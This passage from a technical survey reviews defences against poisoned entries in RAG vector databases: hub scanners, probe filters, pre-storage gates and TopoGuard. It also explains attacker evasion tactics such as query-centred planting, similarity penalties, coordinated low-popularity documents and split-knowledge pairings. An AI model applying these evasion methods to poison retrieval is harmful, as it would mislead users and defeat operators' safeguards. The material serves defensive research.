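Defenders who correct scores or retrain encoders try to limit a planted entry's effect but leave it in the database. They can instead find and delete the entry, or refuse to store it. Most detectors rely on the fact that an entry must be a near neighbour of many queries to appear in many results.

### Neighbour-based detectors for classifiers

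Two well-known detectors from 2018 used neighbours to find altered images. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, by Papernot and McDaniel, is the Deep k-NN method that AdvKNN later attacked. It distrusts a prediction when the labels of the image's neighbours disagree. Ma and co-authors used local intrinsic dimensionality instead. A standard estimate of it, from the distances d₁ ≤ ... ≤ dₖ to an image's k nearest neighbours, is

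−1 / [(1/k) Σ log(dᵢ/dₖ)].

Neighbours at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give a local intrinsic dimensionality estimate of 1.7, while neighbours at 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 12.5. Altered images tended to have higher estimates than ordinary ones, so a classifier could learn to separate them.

Both detectors did well against the attacks their inventors tried, but other researchers later defeated them with adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows about such a detector can add a term to the loss that pulls the image towards stored images of the wrong class, until its neighbours belong to that class and its distances to them look ordinary. Sabour and colleagues had already moved images into similar positions without trying to evade a detector.

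A convincing trial lets the attacker optimise against the detector, checks that the attack still does its original damage when it evades detection, and reports the false-positive rate. Few trials on vector databases do all three.

### Counting hits from probes

Li and colleagues tested a simple filter against their Black-Hole Attack, which plants vectors at the centres of clusters.

1. Divide the stored vectors into clusters and pick 0.1% of each cluster, or at least one vector, as probes.
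2. Find each probe's nearest neighbours in the database.
3. Count how many probes retrieve each stored vector.
4. Take the median of these counts, leaving out the zeros, and delete every vector whose count is more than twice the median.

The probes never retrieve most of the vectors, so if the median included zero counts, it would be zero and the filter would delete everything the probes retrieved. If the positive counts are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 9, their median is 1 and the filter deletes only the vector with nine hits.

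The table shows MO@10, the planted share of the top ten, before and after filtering.

| Dataset | Centres computed from the stored vectors | Centres computed from public queries |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.97%, 7.09% | 93.36%, 91.90% |
| MSMARCO | 54.87%, 1.50% | 38.99%, 17.37% |
| NQ | 52.91%, 1.63% | 81.45%, 68.13% |

The filter nearly stopped the attacker who had exported the whole database, but on HotpotQA it had almost no effect on the attacker who used public queries. The results differ because the defender uses stored documents as probes, which reveal vectors that are close to many documents. A vector planted among the queries can be close to many queries but few documents.

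For example, suppose a planted vector has a cosine similarity of 0.60 to a typical user's query and 0.55 to a typical document. The query's best genuine match scores 0.50, while a document's nearest other document scores 0.70. Searches that use documents as probes then return other documents and add nothing to the planted vector's count, but a user's query returns the planted vector first.

A defender could fix this by using public queries as probes. The attack works because these queries resemble the victim's real ones, so they should also land close to the planted vectors and expose them. Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

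The filter is fast enough to run regularly. With an HNSW index, the probe searches took between 2.1 and 6.1 seconds, compared with 2,000 to 25,000 seconds for exact search. Recall@10 after filtering was between 94.5% and 96.3%, so the filter probably also deleted some useful natural hubs.

### Looking for tight groups

SeCon-RAG, a defence for retrieval-augmented generation, includes a filter that divides the database into clusters and flags vectors suspiciously close to a cluster's centre. When Li and colleagues tested this filter on HotpotQA with 10,000 clusters, it flagged 98.3% of the vectors planted at the centres of document clusters. It flagged only 13.5% of those built from public queries, because query clusters and document clusters have different centres.

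Even an attacker with full access might get past this filter by planting vectors a little off-centre. In the earlier example of normally distributed data in 100 dimensions, a vector planted 5 away from the centre would be about 11.2 from a typical point, compared with 13.1 for the favoured natural point. It would still be a much stronger hub than the data would normally produce. The filter would catch it only if it flagged vectors that far from the centre, and flagging vectors farther out would delete more genuine documents.

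TrustRAG checks for planted entries only when someone searches. It splits each list of ten results into two groups and flags the denser one, on the assumption that planted entries resemble each other. In Li and colleagues' test, it flagged 73.7% of planted vectors when the attacker had used the stored documents and 58.3% when the attacker had used public queries.

Even at these rates, many of the remaining results are planted, because planted vectors had already taken most of the list. If an average list contains 7.7 planted results and TrustRAG removes 73.7% of them, 2.0 remain alongside at most 2.3 genuine ones. With centres built from public queries, 9.3 planted results fall to 3.9, alongside at most 0.7 genuine ones, so the language model would still receive mostly planted text. TrustRAG also leaves the planted vectors in the database, so it has to filter them out again at every search.

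Filtering each list can remove many harmless documents when few or none are planted. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* tested RAGDefender, another method that clusters the retrieved documents, on lists of five results. When one of the five was planted, RAGDefender removed it 21.3% of the time and removed 63.3% of the harmless documents. When none was planted, it removed 79.3% of the harmless documents. Genuine answers to the same question often resemble each other too, which probably makes them hard to tell apart from a planted group.

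### Scanning a whole database for hubs

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from Cisco that looks for hubs in vector databases and works with FAISS, Pinecone, Qdrant and Weaviate. Cisco's *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* describes the scanner's targets as items "too popular to be true". The scanner sends many probe queries to the database and combines several scores for each item.

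The main score measures how far an item's hit rate lies above the median, in units based on the median absolute deviation. A few extreme hubs hardly affect these two statistics but could greatly inflate a mean and standard deviation. A second score measures how evenly an item's hits are spread across clusters of queries. The scanner also groups near-duplicates and checks whether an item keeps its hits after small random changes to the queries.

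Habler and colleagues tested the scanner on two image collections and one collection of financial texts, each with about 5,000 items. They created hubs with Zhang and colleagues' method, but optimised the embeddings directly instead of altering real images or texts. On each image collection, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the ten planted hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. On the financial texts, the top five were the five planted hubs.

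These hubs are easy to detect because, like Zhang and colleagues' universal hubs, they are retrieved for far more queries than natural hubs. Hubs for one topic were much harder to find. When Habler and colleagues added 15 harmless universal hubs to a collection with ten planted topic hubs, the harmless ones took all ten places on the list of suspects, so the scanner found none of the planted ones. It found all ten when it used only queries about the planted hubs' topic. A real operator wouldn't know which topic to check, and scanning every topic would produce a list of suspects for each one.

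The scanner's stability test has an unexplained contradiction. The test scores an item as more suspicious if it keeps its hits when the queries change slightly. Habler and colleagues say the test catches hubs made by averaging documents, but these hubs lost up to 68% of their hits under larger changes, which should make them look less suspicious.

They also scanned a million ordinary passages from MS MARCO to see how many harmless items would look like attacks. None scored above 10, while the hubs in the earlier tests scored between 13 and 17. The gap is encouraging, but those hubs came from much smaller collections. Planting hubs among the million passages would show whether they still score that high.

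The main score also loses accuracy when planted items make up much of the collection, because they become part of what the scanner treats as normal. When planted items made up no more than 2% of a collection, the score separated them perfectly from harmless ones. At 10%, a planted item in a collection of computer code outscored a harmless one only 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. Habler and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the scanner for future work.

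### Checking a document before storing it

A periodic scan leaves a planted entry in place until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, instead check each document before the database accepts it. They keep a set of sample queries, called sentinels, and record each one's similarity to its tenth-nearest stored document. They then count the sentinels for which a new document exceeds this similarity, and so would enter the top ten, and hold the document for review if there are too many. This is the same count of overlapping balls that determines a planted point's in-degree, but with the balls centred on queries instead of stored points.

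The main test used 5,571 sentinels and 100,000 documents about finance, medicine and science. On average, a document appears in the top ten for about 0.56 sentinels. Pathak and Sharma chose a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary documents. This threshold works out at about four sentinels. The check and the updates it requires took 3.1% of the total time to add a document.

The gate caught every universal hub. In the tests on topic hubs, the attacker could increase a penalty on similarity to other queries, making the hubs less visible to queries outside the topic but reducing their reach within it.

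| Penalty | Topic queries that return the hub | All queries that return the hub | Hubs the gate caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | 0.0% | 35.5% |

By the time the hub could usually get past the gate, it reached few queries even on its own topic. This test is partly adaptive, because the penalty is a direct way to avoid a detector that counts hits over all topics. These attacks optimised vectors directly. When Pathak and Sharma instead built hubs from actual words, the gate caught an average of 91% of them over five runs, and 79% in the worst run.

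They also tried a separate threshold for each topic, which didn't help. They say this is because the centres of different topics point partly in the same direction, so a document that moves towards one topic's queries also moves towards those of many other topics. But in one isolated topic with only 50 queries, an effective hub escaped both versions of the gate. The detection rate also depended on the encoder, and with e5-large-v2 the gate caught only 58% of topic hubs.

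The test favours the gate in two ways. The sentinels came from the same topics as the attacker's target queries, so the defender had the kind of probes that Li and colleagues' filter lacked. Pathak and Sharma also leave out attacks that use many documents together, so each hub had to attract its queries alone.

The gate also flagged 86% of the natural hubs, defined as the 1% of documents that appeared in the most results. This is nearly unavoidable, because a rule that flags 1% of ordinary documents based on how many queries they attract will mostly flag the 1% that attract the most. Some may attract many queries because they answer many questions, so rejecting them automatically could do more harm than rejecting a random 1%.

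### Many entries that each attract few queries

*Poisoning the Neighborhood* tested two forms of hub detection against its own attack, in which 40 or 60 documents together cover one topic. One method counted how often each document appeared among other items' nearest neighbours, and the other counted the links each document received in the HNSW index. With thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless documents, neither method caught any of the planted documents, although the attack reached most new questions on its topic.

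A group of planted documents can easily stay below such a threshold. Suppose a topic accounts for 0.1% of all queries, and 40 planted documents fill the top ten results for every query on it. On average, each document appears in a quarter of the topic's result lists, or 0.025% of all result lists. The threshold in Pathak and Sharma's collection was about 0.07%, so no single document would look unusually popular, even though the attacker would control every answer on the topic.

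The attack was not designed to avoid hub detectors, so an adaptive version might do better still. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* also cites a later paper by Pathak and Sharma in which coordinated documents evade checks made before storage. A defender could count hits for groups of similar documents, but documents on any popular subject also attract many queries as a group.

### Evidence split across passages

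An attacker can also plant documents that are harmless individually but mislead a language model that reads them together. For example, one document might say that Boeing has its main facilities in Seattle, and another that Seattle is a hub for drug trafficking. A model that retrieves both might wrongly connect Boeing with drugs. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *TopoGuard*, call this a split-knowledge attack and look for it in the links between the retrieved passages.

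TopoGuard builds a small k-NN graph for each question. In the experiments, the graph's points were six sentences, three from each of two documents. TopoGuard links each sentence to the four most similar ones and weights each link by cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero. Many strong links should connect the two documents if they belong together, but the graph should nearly split in two if the attacker has combined unrelated subjects.

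There are four versions of the detector.

- **Spectral gap** uses the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a rescaled form of the matrix used in spectral clustering. It is zero when the graph is in two separate pieces.
- **Conductance** uses the corresponding eigenvector to split the graph in two, then divides the link weight between the parts by the total link weight of the smaller part.
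- **Modularity** measures how much more strongly the sentences link within groups than they would by chance.
- **Spectral gap with entities** gives 40% of the weight to the spectral gap and 60% to how many named people, places and organisations the documents share.

If all six sentences are linked, with a similarity of 0.6 within each document and w between documents, then λ₂ is 6w/(1.2 + 3w). This is 0.86 when w is 0.3 and 0.22 when w is 0.05, so the loosely connected documents look much more suspicious.

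The graph has only six sentences, and each links to four of the five others, so at most three of the 15 possible links can be missing. Because the pattern of links can vary so little, the detectors must depend mostly on how strong the links are.

Dahal and Xiong tested the attacks on questions that need facts from more than one document. They made each attack by replacing one of the two documents with one that was relevant to the topic but not connected to the other. The table shows the share of attacks caught with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. It also shows the share of harmless questions flagged in a separate test, for the quarter of questions whose documents were furthest apart.

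| Detector | Attacks caught: HotpotQA, MuSiQue | Hardest harmless questions flagged: HotpotQA, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral gap | 26.6%, 5.7% | 1.6%, 3.4% |
| Conductance | 29.6%, 5.5% | 1.3%, 3.4% |
| Modularity | 35.1%, 7.3% | 3.2%, 5.4% |
| Spectral gap with entities | 32.6%, 5.6% | 1.9%, 3.4% |
| Average similarity, no graph | 20.1%, 2.4% | 5.3%, 1.7% |

Dahal and Xiong stress that the version with entities caught 21 times as many attacks on HotpotQA as LlamaGuard-2, a model that detects unsafe text. But LlamaGuard-2 caught only 1.5%, as might be expected when every document is harmless on its own. The average similarity of the sentences, which doesn't require a graph, is a fairer comparison and caught 20.1%.

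Attacks are harder to detect in MuSiQue because its genuine questions often connect very different subjects, and a similarity graph can't show whether a surprising connection is true. Among its hardest harmless questions, the two documents were on average further apart than the documents in the HotpotQA attacks.

The detection theorem doesn't solve this problem because it requires a clear gap between the conductance of harmless graphs and that of attacks. For example, if attacks can reach 0.04, every harmless graph must have at least 0.4. The low detection rates suggest that the two ranges overlap too much in real cases. One step of the proof also treats the links as if they varied independently, and Dahal and Xiong call the resulting bound heuristic.

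### TopoGuard against an informed attacker

Dahal and Xiong then assumed that the attacker knew the detector and its threshold. The attacker could add three random harmless sentences, choose the best of 32 documents to connect the two halves, insert documents whose embeddings lie between those of the two halves, or replace the second document with one of the 256 most similar to the first.

| Attacks caught | Original attack | Random sentences | Best connector | Documents in between | Similar document |
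|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral gap | 26.6% | 42.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 1.3% |
| Conductance | 29.5% | 27.1% | 12.2% | 17.2% | 1.2% |
| Modularity | 35.1% | 54.8% | 7.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Spectral gap with entities | 33.0% | 56.8% | 37.5% | 53.3% | 1.4% |

Adding sentences sometimes made attacks easier to detect, but this may be partly because Dahal and Xiong had set the detection threshold for lists of six sentences. In another test, applying a six-sentence threshold to harmless lists of ten sentences raised the false-positive rate to between 5.2% and 6.5%. Testing harmless lists with the same number of added sentences would show how much of the increase in detection came from the attack itself.

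Attackers defeated every version of the detectors by choosing a similar document. The detectors caught about 1% of these attacks, roughly the rate at which they flag harmless questions. The tactic limits attackers to false connections between related subjects, but these include many harmful ones, such as linking a drug to a disease it doesn't treat.

TopoGuard is also poorly suited to detecting a single planted passage. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, uses passages written to match a particular question, and these fit in closely with the genuine results. When one sentence in a list of six was planted, the spectral-gap version caught 1% of attacks and, on average, scored the attacked lists as slightly less suspicious than harmless ones.

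### When most alarms are false

Planted entries are usually rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. In a database of 1,000,000 entries, 100 of them planted, a detector that catches 98% of planted entries with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 98 planted entries and 9,999 legitimate ones.

| | Entries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 98 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
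| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,097 |

Only 98 of the 10,097 flags are correct, so someone who checked the flagged entries in random order would look at about 100 harmless ones for every planted one. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

The result depends heavily on how many entries are planted. The Black-Hole Attack's usual budget of 1% would put about 10,000 planted vectors in such a database, and about half of the same detector's flags would then be correct. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* planted only 40 documents among 2 million. When it tried to detect them by how unpredictable their wording was to a language model, catching 20 of them also meant removing about 512,000 harmless documents, so only about one flag in 25,600 was correct. The 20 that remained could still reach about 61% of questions on their topic.

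Detectors that check each search have the same problem. Dahal and Xiong point out that a service with a million harmless queries a day would flag 10,000 of them at a 1% false-positive rate. They suggest responding to a flag by warning the language model, searching again, or passing the results to a slower and more careful checker.

A second check can greatly reduce false flags if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it also caught 98% of planted entries and flagged 1% of harmless ones, about 96 planted and 100 harmless entries would fail both checks, so nearly half of the entries still flagged would be planted. But two hub detectors would tend to make the same mistakes, because both are likely to flag natural hubs. A check of an entry's text or source would be more independent.

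Pathak and Sharma propose judging the natural hubs that their gate flags by their source, but they didn't test the two checks together. Rejecting every document from an untrusted source would be much less practical on its own, because the operator would have to trust the sources of at least 99% of harmless documents in advance to keep the false-positive rate at 1%.
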